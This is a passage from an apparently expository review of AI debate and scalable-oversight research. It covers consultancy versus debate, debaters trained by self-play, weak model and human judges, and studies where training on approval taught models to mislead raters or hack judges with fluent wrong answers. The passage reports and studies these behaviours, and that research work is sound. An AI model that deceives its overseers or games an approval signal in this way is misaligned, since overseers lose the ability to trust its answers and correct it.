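Consultancy might have matched debate if the human consultants had been able to choose which answer to argue for. Judges were right in 60% of sessions with dishonest consultants and 74% of consultancy sessions overall. If about half the consultants were honest, judges were right about 88% of the time with the honest ones. If consultants had chosen their answer and picked the right one six times in seven, and judges had behaved as before, judges would have been right 84% of the time, the same as in debate. Fabien Roger proposed a similar baseline, in which the untrusted model chooses which answer to argue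 for, in a 2024 post on "open consultancy", which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites.

Forcing half the consultants to lie does have one advantage, which is that it reveals what lying would earn. If a client paid $100 for a convincing answer, an honest consultant in this experiment could have expected $88 and a dishonest one $40. Arguing for the truth would have earned $48 more. In debate, an expert who argued for the truth against a liar would have earned $84 and the liar $16, a difference of $68. (Between two debaters who can both choose their side, the difference is only $34, because two honest debaters split the wins.)

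By this measure, both payment rules rewarded the truth. Debate made the judges more accurate, but the rule without debate already favoured honest experts. The results show no equivalent of the physicist whose wrong answers sound better than the right ones, at least when judges know that the expert may well be lying. A client who had come to trust the consultant would be easier to fool.

The objection weakens the claim that developers would gain ten points of accuracy by switching to debate more than it weakens the debate figures. The size of that gain depends on how often their model would have lied without an opponent. The honest side's 84% win rate in human debates doesn't depend on the comparison with consultancy.

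### Why GPT-4 gained nothing from an opponent

The advantage of debate did not carry over to GPT-4 in 2023, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. They could spot its clumsy lies, but were left in doubt when it argued poorly for the right answer. Judges also learned to ask GPT-4 about the answer it was not defending, because it often argued for that answer instead.

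An opponent adds little when the liar is already so easy to catch, and GPT-4 was also a weak opponent. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. In its debate about Pashkov, both copies of the model kept returning to the remark about disturbances near the United States. The judge called the debate circular and ended it with 65% confidence in the right answer.

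This result is not evidence against debate with models in general. Michael and colleagues thought that models might soon argue well enough for debate to matter, and said that they might not have prompted GPT-4 well. They also predicted, from the contrast between GPT-4 and the students, that debate would improve and consultancy would get worse as experts became more skilled. But people and GPT-4 differ in many ways besides skill, so the prediction needed a test in which only skill changed.

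### Choosing the most persuasive of sixteen arguments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made 20 debaters of different strengths without training them. One model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument (32 in one test), and a second model picked the version most likely to persuade. Like the judge, the second model could not read the story, and it was not told which answer was right. The researchers varied the debaters' strength by changing the underlying model and the number of versions, and sometimes by adding a round of criticism and revision.

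Debates lasted three rounds, and a tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the story. These were the results with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert, choosing from 16 versions:

| | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo scored about 92% when it could read the story, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap that came from not having read it. The human results came from 21 judges, chosen from 30 for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, not for answering correctly. The final phase had 953 judgments, which makes this a larger test than the student debates. The 88% is not comparable with the students' 84%, because the judges, rules and question selection all differed.

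Debate now had the advantage it had lacked with GPT-4, partly because consultants had become more convincing when they argued for a wrong answer. With the same $100 fee and GPT-4-Turbo as judge, a consultant would have earned only $8 more by arguing for the truth, while a debater would have earned $52 more.

More importantly, when different debaters competed, each was more persuasive on the correct side, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. In debates between two copies of the same model, judges were more accurate when the copies were more persuasive. With consultants, however, the more versions a consultant could choose from, the more it gained when defending a wrong answer, and the less accurate the judge became.

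Michael and colleagues had predicted this from their results with students. A newer experiment, which used different questions, found a similar pattern. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that arguing for the truth gave models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders, perhaps because the models were more persuasive in general. The persuaders had no opponents, so the experiment does not show whether debate would have restored the advantage.

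Debaters with the right answer may have won partly because their opponents were reluctant to lie. Developers had already trained all these models to be helpful and honest, and Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded. They reduced the problem by choosing tempting wrong answers and adjusting the instructions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) likewise found that models were most persuasive when their assigned position matched their beliefs, though arguing against those beliefs could produce more elaborate, higher-quality arguments. A model that had learned to lie without reluctance could therefore win more often with a wrong answer.

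The trend in Khan and colleagues' results is some evidence against this explanation, since selecting for persuasiveness should have filtered out half-hearted lies. But choosing the best of 16 attempts applies mild pressure. A kind of lie that the model almost never produces will rarely appear among the 16, whereas training can make it common.

### How much of the work the quotations do

If the judge only needs to see the right passage, hiding the story from the judge makes debate look good. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses the same kind of debate, argues that hiding the text forces the judge to rely on the quality of the arguments. Khan and colleagues' tests suggest that the quality of the quotations matters more. When they removed the quotation tool, judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy. Judges were much more accurate with quotations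 alone than with quotations and arguments together, so the arguments mostly helped whoever was defending the wrong answer.

Parrish and colleagues had found something similar with people. The writers' quotations helped judges, but their arguments didn't. The test may favor quotations. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of tests for models that read long texts, reports that most QuALITY questions can be answered by extracting paragraphs. To avoid the easiest cases, Michael and colleagues kept only questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, but their debaters still revealed just 3.5% of the story on average.

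The judge may still need an opponent. Human consultants quoted more of the story than human debaters did, 5.8% on average, but their judges still did worse. The judge lacked the passage that a dishonest expert had a reason to leave out, like the one about the stolen car. An opponent who has read the story will look for that passage, much as the rival dealer in the used-car example produced the certificate that the seller withheld.

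The comparison also shows that the result depends on evidence the judge can check. Khan and colleagues said that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell. They expected useful debates on other subjects to need their own kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics. They added that models may know things that no source they could cite would confirm. On such questions, the judge, like the physicist's client, has nothing to check.

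### Training a model to win

Choosing arguments from 16 attempts does not change the model itself. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported that attempts at Anthropic to train debaters on QuALITY had not made judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to report that such training did.

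Their debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, small even then. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had trained to imitate the verdicts of the human judges in the two earlier studies. Without this training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time.

The debater first learned from transcripts of the students' debates and of GPT-4 debates. It then trained on debates against itself, using a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that is easier to run than standard reinforcement learning:

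1. The model writes two different speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate.
2. Each speech leads to its own continuation of the debate, and the judge states how confident it is in that side at the end. This confidence is the reward.
3. A formula turns the difference between the two rewards into a target, which is the probability that the first speech is the better one.
4. Training adjusts the model so that its own preference between the speeches moves towards the target, without letting it drift too far from where it started.

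The formula for the third step is σ(γr₁ − γr₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards, γ is a fixed scaling factor and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If γ were 10, to pick a number for illustration, and the judge ended 70% confident after one speech and 50% after the other, the target would be σ(2), or 88%. If both speeches left the judge equally confident, the target would be 50%, and the model would learn nothing about which to prefer.

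This procedure never uses the correct answer. The model learned only to win, and as Kenton and colleagues point out, it was defending a wrong answer half the time. Judges nevertheless became about 4 percentage points more accurate when they judged debates between copies of the trained model (p < 10⁻⁶). Training a consultant in the same way to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such improvement.

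This partly answers the worry about reluctant liars. Half the training rewarded the model for arguing successfully for wrong answers, which gave it an incentive to overcome its reluctance, but the honest side still gained more. However, the model was small, each debate had only two turns, and the judge knew that quotations were genuine. The trained debaters also learned to use real quotations to support claims that the quotations didn't establish. In a debate about why a family was travelling through space, one copy of the model argued that they were missionaries, quoting a character who looked forward to having many children. Its opponent argued that they were travelling to make money, quoting a grandfather's boast about his fortune. The software could confirm that the characters made these remarks, but not that either remark explained the journey.

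Arnesen and colleagues also introduced a better baseline, which they called double consultancy. One consultant argues for each answer and the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant sees the other's case. The only difference from debate is that there are no rebuttals. Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate.

Much of the apparent benefit of debate may therefore come from hearing both sides. That fits the two-turn experiment with freelancers, where rebuttals added nothing. But debate became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, and double consultancy did not become more accurate as its consultants did. This comparison is not quite a fair test of rebuttal, because the consultants had trained to persuade a judge on their own, not to beat a rival. Testing whether rebuttal matters in training would require training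 models to win double consultancies and comparing them with trained debaters.

### What carried over to models

Michael and colleagues compared students with GPT-4 and predicted that skill would help debate and harm consultancy. This prediction was the most useful thing to carry over from human experts to models. Khan and colleagues then found both trends among models of different strengths. Arnesen and colleagues also found that debate improved with training, but in their results consultancy neither improved nor clearly declined. Human judges reached the right answer more often in debate than in consultancy whether the experts were students or GPT-4-Turbo, so debate's advantage did not depend on having a human expert.

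Neither the size of the advantage nor some of the advice about procedure carried over. Michael and colleagues thought the judge's questions were important to their success, but Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate when they only read a finished transcript. Longer debates gave the students more chance to refute a lie, but GPT-4-Turbo judged best after one or two rounds, and a weaker model judge got worse with more. On the same transcripts, human judges were underconfident and model judges were overconfident. Model judges also preferred longer arguments and could change their verdict when the two answers swapped places. A payment rule that works with human judges may therefore need changes before a model can judge, even if the experts behave the same way.

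The early failures also show that a single rule's failure with people is weak evidence about models, unless there is some reason to think that no better rule exists. The pessimistic half of the transfer claim is that rules which fail with people are a bad sign for models. Anyone who had applied it to the two 2022 experiments would have expected little from models on this task. But the result changed within a year, with skilled debaters, longer exchanges and a judge who could not search the story.

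By late 2026, GPT-4-Turbo and an 8-billion-parameter Llama are outdated as debaters, and the exact percentages are a poor guide to current models. The role of the missing passage is less likely to become outdated. In every experiment where debate helped, the opponent had read the story and the judge had not. When the judge has read everything and still can't work out the answer, the opponent has to supply something other than a quotation.

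## Models as experts when the judge can see everything

A client who hires a physicist can often read everything the physicist reads. The judge of the floating-ice puzzle had the whole question and wasn't missing any text, but didn't understand displacement, and an expert could help only by explaining it. Tasks where the judge can see all the information put the judge in the same position, so they test the transfer claim better than the reading test, where an honest debater could often win by finding the right passage.

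Researchers have mostly run such tests on existing models, without training them to debate. The results show how good a reward the judge's verdicts would provide, but not how training on that reward would change a model.

### Replacing the expert and replacing the judge

The OpenAI team reasoned from contests in which people played every role. Developers who turn such a contest into a training method usually replace the human experts with models. At the same time, they replace the human judge with a weaker model, because human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect.

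The transfer claim is about experts, so it concerns only the first change. When a debate between models goes badly with a model judge, the judge may be the cause, and the experts may have argued just as people would.

Testing the first change alone would require human experts and model experts to argue before the same judges. Michael and colleagues did this with students and GPT-4, but on the hidden-information reading test. There is no such matched comparison for visible-information tasks. People argued visible-information questions in the OpenAI physics trials and in Boudreau and McCubbins's mathematics rounds, but the questions, judges and rules were unlike those in any experiment with models.

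The second change is easier to isolate because people and models can judge the same debates. When Carro and colleagues tried this in 2026, the two kinds of judge reacted differently. In most other experiments where the judge could see everything, models played every role, so a poor result could come from the experts or the judge.

### Early results with models in every role

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran a broad early test in 2024, covering mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, as well as texts hidden from the judge. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on the tasks where the judge could see everything. Debate offered little benefit over letting the judge answer alone, and Carro and colleagues note that it could make the judge less accurate. This happened both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model.

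Both failures make sense, because a judge that is the same model as the debaters already has most of the knowledge they could explain, and a far weaker judge may not be able to follow the explanation. If so, debate would work best when the gap in ability is moderate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggested that the failures may also arise because developers train models to answer questions directly, so judging an argument between two other models is an unfamiliar task.

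They also tested versions in which an expert chooses which answer to defend. In "open debate", one debater picks an answer and the other has to oppose it. In "open consultancy", the single expert picks. Ordinary consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant is forced to lie half the time, and open consultancy removes that requirement. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, point out that open consultancy was hard to beat reliably, both in the 2024 experiments and in their own. If the model is usually right, a judge who believes everything it says will score well without exercising any oversight.

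### A critic who is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal let both sides choose what to argue. A proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree or disagree. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge that can see the problem and the solution decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic.

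The experiments used 976 problems from programming competitions and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver has to work out the rule behind a set of grids. A computer can check the answers to both kinds of problem. The proposer was always the stronger model. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

Accuracy would have been a misleading score here, for the reason just given, so the researchers used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones. For each of the two verdicts, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right and the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. Suppose 60% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts them all. For "correct", the shares are 60% and 100%, which gives an F1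 of 75%. For "incorrect", F1 is zero. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 37.5%, although the judge is right 60% of the time.

The last two columns of the table come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. They give the share in which the judge worked through the solution itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
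|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Grids | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Only the first three gains are statistically significant. With a simpler prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. In the three successful pairings, debate mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions. They accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and about as many correct ones. This helps training more than accepting more correct solutions would, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model to repeat it, while rejecting a correct one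 only withholds a reward.

The researchers propose that debate helps when the critic is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's speech as if it were testimony. All the models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this did not predict where debate would help.

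The first condition resembles what Block and his co-authors found in their laboratory court, where the adversarial procedure did better only if the opponent had a clue about the hidden fact. It is also a modest requirement, since a rival who knows no more than the judge is unlikely to help. But the evidence for the two conditions is thin, and the paper calls its explanation a hypothesis. The researchers derived the conditions from the same five pairings that the conditions explain. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell which one matters. The successful pairings were also the most capable.

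The critic in this experiment had no incentive to mislead anyone, since it could argue for whichever side it judged correct. The proposer also defended a solution it had produced in earnest. In the successful pairings, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic's own score. That is a good result when the adviser is sincere, but a client who fears that the physicist is lying needs a judge who can also resist a misleading adviser, which the experiment did not test.

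This may be why rebuttals did not measurably change the judge's score. When the researchers removed them and kept only the solution and the critic's opening, 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. In the mathematical proofs, the long exchange is there to catch a debater who keeps moving the lie. A proposer who has made an honest mistake does not do that, so one good objection can be enough. The researchers note that they measured only the verdicts, and that rebuttals might still be useful in training.

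### People judging debates between models

Carro and colleagues used people as judges and models as experts, the combination most relevant to replacing the expert with a model. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

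Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair of statements for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. In the supersonic debate, the honest debater cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The dishonest debater, who had not yet seen this argument, wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Participants chose a statement before and after the debate, and were told not to look anything up. In consultancy, participants questioned a single copy of the model, which argued for one of the statements.

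The study kept responses from 507 people, spread over five versions of the experiment. These are the two main ones:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

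The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests). Consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate. As a group, they were right about half the time, roughly as often as someone who always believed the consultant would have been.

However, about 60% of the consultancy group began with the right general view of the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist, compared with 51% of the debate group. The debate group's initial accuracy was also below 50%, so people who read the debate and then guessed at random would have improved too. Guessing doesn't fully explain the result, since far more people changed to the right answer than to the wrong one. Accuracy also rose from 62% to 70% among those who started with the right general view, whereas guessing would have lowered it.

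Carro and colleagues tested each group against its own starting point but did not report a test of debate against consultancy for human judges. The groups' final scores were 9 points apart, and a rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Their improvements differed by more, 19 points, and chance would produce a gap of that size only about 3% of the time, but this gap partly reflects the debate group's low start. Average pay also differed, at £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy.

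Two other groups in the study also read a debate and answered on their own before discussing it with other people or with models. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% in one group and from 50% to 54% in the other, but neither rise was significant after correction. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Debate therefore probably helped these readers, but by closer to 10 points than 16. The combined rise is about 13 points better than the change under consultancy, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way.

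It is also debatable how well these questions represent a lack of understanding. Although nobody hid a text from the participants, most of them lacked facts that the debaters knew, and anyone who had heard of Concorde could answer the supersonic question without difficult reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that their task is structurally simple. But it was harder than the reading test in one respect, because no software confirmed the debaters' claims. Readers improved even though a debater could have made up a fact without being caught.

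A more determined liar might have exploited this better. The researchers required debaters to keep a consistent overall position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards agreement.

### The same debates, judged by models

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to eight models and got mixed results. Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant.

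| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

The first five models had little to learn, because most of these facts were probably in their training data. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a judge who lacks understanding. The three small models are more informative, because each had room to improve but got worse.

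Much of that decline came from the order of the arguments. Each model judged every debate twice, once in each order. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true statement's defender came first and 27.3% of the time when that defender came second. Averaging over both orders can cancel out such a bias, but Gemma's average was 47.5%. With Gemma as the judge in the invented contest for $100, an honest debater facing a liar would expect $47.50 and the liar $52.50. Gemma would therefore provide no incentive to be honest, whereas human readers of the same debates would have provided one.

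Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%, and was no more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The experts were not to blame, since people had learned something from the same model's arguments. This is the clearest evidence that a benefit that remains when models replace human experts can disappear when a model also replaces the human judge, though it is not conclusive because people and models started with such different levels of knowledge.

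The researchers tried to make the comparison fairer by instructing some model judges to hold a false general view. Debate then corrected some models and misled others. Starting from a false view, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. People who really held a false view went from 20% to 44%. But the models were only role-playing. The researchers told them to answer from the assigned perspective and also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons, and a model might weigh one instruction more heavily than the other. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a model judge treats its own mistakes.

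### Judges who have already made up their minds

Rahman and colleagues had asked a similar question in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They divided both human and model judges into those with mainstream beliefs and those with sceptical ones. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did better than consultancy in that study, and models with human-like personas judged more accurately than people or models without personas. People gained less than in the newer experiment, but they started from a higher level. The two studies gave models beliefs in similar ways and got different results, so neither result should be assumed to hold for model judges in general.

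A judge may also have a fixed opinion about the expert. The physicist's client probably assumes that physicists are usually right about physics. Recchia and colleagues studied what happens when people know that a model is usually but not always right. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions with the help of GPT-3.5, which they could question freely. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but the people using it were right only 69% of the time. Others, who also saw the model's arguments for both answers in what the researchers called a one-turn debate, were right 73% of the time. That was not significantly different from the model alone, so these people would have done about as well by always accepting its answers.

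People who seem to be supervising a model may be deferring to it. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people talking to a model answered factual questions better than either could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that people who got the answer right had sent fewer messages, 4.5 on average compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. They suggest that many participants relied on their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy can raise accuracy while giving the model no reason to be truthful on questions that people can't answer.

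In the main experiment, 106 freelancers spent several weeks answering 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants read an answer by GPT-4 and could check it online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and in both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers even when they were wrong.

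None of this was debate with several rounds, and Recchia and colleagues say that their null results are weak evidence about more elaborate methods. Recchia also worked with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) on *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Still, the confirmation-bias results show that a judge who has learned to trust a model may stop weighing what its opponent says, and assigning sides to the debaters hides this danger.

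### Asking the experts to settle it themselves

If a judge is too weak to decide between two experts, the experts could try to resolve their disagreement first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrowed this idea from human mediation. Two different models answer a question separately. If their answers differ, they proceed as follows:

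1. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the particular premise or step on which they disagree.
2. Each decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's, and writes a new argument.
3. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

The researchers compared this with double consultancy and with debate, in which both models had to keep defending their first answer. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two experts was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

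| What the judge relied on | Right, on average |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| *For comparison: the stronger expert's first answer* | 64.6% |

Debate did badly here. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50%. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, GPT-4o-mini judged only about a third of the debates correctly. Paying experts according to those verdicts would usually have rewarded the one with the wrong answer. This is close to the physicist problem, in which a wrong answer sounds better than the right one, and having an opponent argue against the wrong answer did not solve it.

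Double consultancy and debate gave each expert the same number of turns and differed mainly in whether the experts could respond to each other. Results were about 8 points worse when they could, whereas rebuttals made no difference in the experiment with critics. The judges may be partly responsible for the drop. Gemma-3-4B is the model that fell below chance when it judged Carro and colleagues' debates. When Jiang and colleagues grouped judges by ability for one pair of experts, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points with the stronger ones.

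Collaboration did better largely because it left the judge little to decide. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the experts persuade each other of the right answer or a wrong one. They often agreed on a wrong answer on Humanity's Last Exam, where judges were right only 38% of the time after one pair collaborated, compared with 57% for double consultancy. Averaged over all questions, trusting the stronger expert would have worked slightly better than any of the methods, although a judge may not know in advance which expert is stronger.

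Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts cooperate in good faith, and say that a dishonest model would make both collaboration and debate vulnerable. With paid experts, the payment rule has to produce that good faith. Jiang and colleagues' method has no such rule, so the models look for the truth only as far as their instructions and earlier training lead them to. If a developer rewarded both experts whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, this judge would accept almost anything they agreed on, and two copies of one model could earn the full reward by agreeing on a convenient falsehood. Peer prediction has the same weakness.

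## Training models on approval alone

If reward affects a model the way money affects the physicist who is paid for answers that look right, then training a model on a weak judge's approval, with no opponent to object, should raise approval more than accuracy. Several researchers tried this between 2024 and 2026, mostly on tasks with known answers so that they could check the judge's beliefs against the correct answers.

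### Raters with three minutes or ten

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used people for the final check. One model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and wrote an argument for its choice, and another wrote programs to solve set problems. Human ratings are too slow and expensive to collect for every answer in training, so the researchers used substitutes. For the reading questions, they trained reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. They trained one on judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' replies. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

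Then 35 freelancers and 10 engineering and computing students judged answers from before and after training. The freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
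|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments from Khan and colleagues | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. At $100 per approved answer, a wrong answer in the first row would have earned $41 on average before training and $65 afterwards. The freelancers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the raters had not become careless. After training, the evidence that the reading model invented was more believable, and the model defended wrong answers more consistently. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and faulty ones more often passed the tests that the students thought of.

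Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning in general.

### A model that had not read the story

The reading results are weaker evidence than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, although the stories average about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from what was left. The reward models received none of the story. When the researchers repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

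They then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the Chatbot Arena reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. They also tried keeping the newer model and the reasoning but shortening the model's stories and hiding them from the reward model again. The model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They had the resources to correct only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human ratings. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, and that a tight length limit may have contributed to the dense, unreadable code.

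Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people, but think the original experiment exaggerated the effect. In their corrected run, the reward model has the story and can, at least in principle, check the answer, so this run doesn't quite test the physicist's situation either. An experiment that matched it would show the story to the model being trained and hide it from the reward model, and neither team ran one.

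### More convincing arithmetic

Grade-school mathematics avoids most of these problems, because each question fits in a few lines and the final number is right or wrong. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had the model Qwen3-4B answer such questions and then judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training favoured the answers the model had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou calls this self-play, although the model had no opponent. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that suppressed reasoning.

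Two rounds of training on the judge's approval alone raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94% on 1,319 test questions, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. In a control run that rewarded correct final numbers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge did not become more lenient.

The damage depends on how often the model is wrong. A judge overstates accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the overstatement cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model started with 21% of its answers right, the overstatement could be at most 79 points, and it reached 74. When the model could reason and started at 84%, the overstatement was 9 points. On a test of factual questions, where the model started at 89%, there was none. Approval therefore works worst on questions near the limit of what a model can do, which are also the questions where its developers are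 likely to need help.

The new mistakes fooled other judges too. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the training, accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% after. Zhou also tried rewarding only answers that judges from three model families all accepted, but the share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%.

Making the judge write down its own answer before assessing the model's did work. The judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when its instructions only told it to recompute the answer. But this judge could solve 93% of the questions on its own. On programming problems, a smaller judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong did no better with this method. The method helps a judge who could have done the work but didn't, so it wouldn't help a layperson who can't do the physics.

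### Is it the judge or the gap?

A judge can be weak in itself or weak compared with the model it is judging. If only the judge's own ability matters, a good judge should stay useful as models improve. If the gap between judge and model matters, the same judge becomes less reliable as models improve.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by training models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on similar mathematics questions, in 12 pairings with eight judges. Approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. Training on the true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points. It gave the smaller model no clear gain, so we can't blame the judges for that model's failure to improve. They may still be to blame where it got worse. These are some of the results for the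 smaller model, which began with 33% of its answers right:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Larger judges resisted wrong solutions better than smaller ones from the same family, but judges of about the same size from different families differed widely. The wrong solutions they accepted were mostly fluent but had a wrong setup or an arithmetic error.

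Two of the pairings count against the gap explanation. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger advantage over the 0.5-billion model than the 7-billion judge had over the 1.5-billion model, so the explanation predicts that it would take at least as long to fool. But it reached Wang's threshold for a fooled judge after about 26 training steps, compared with 90 for the other pairing. Across all 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be less deeply fooled by the end (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could have been due to chance.

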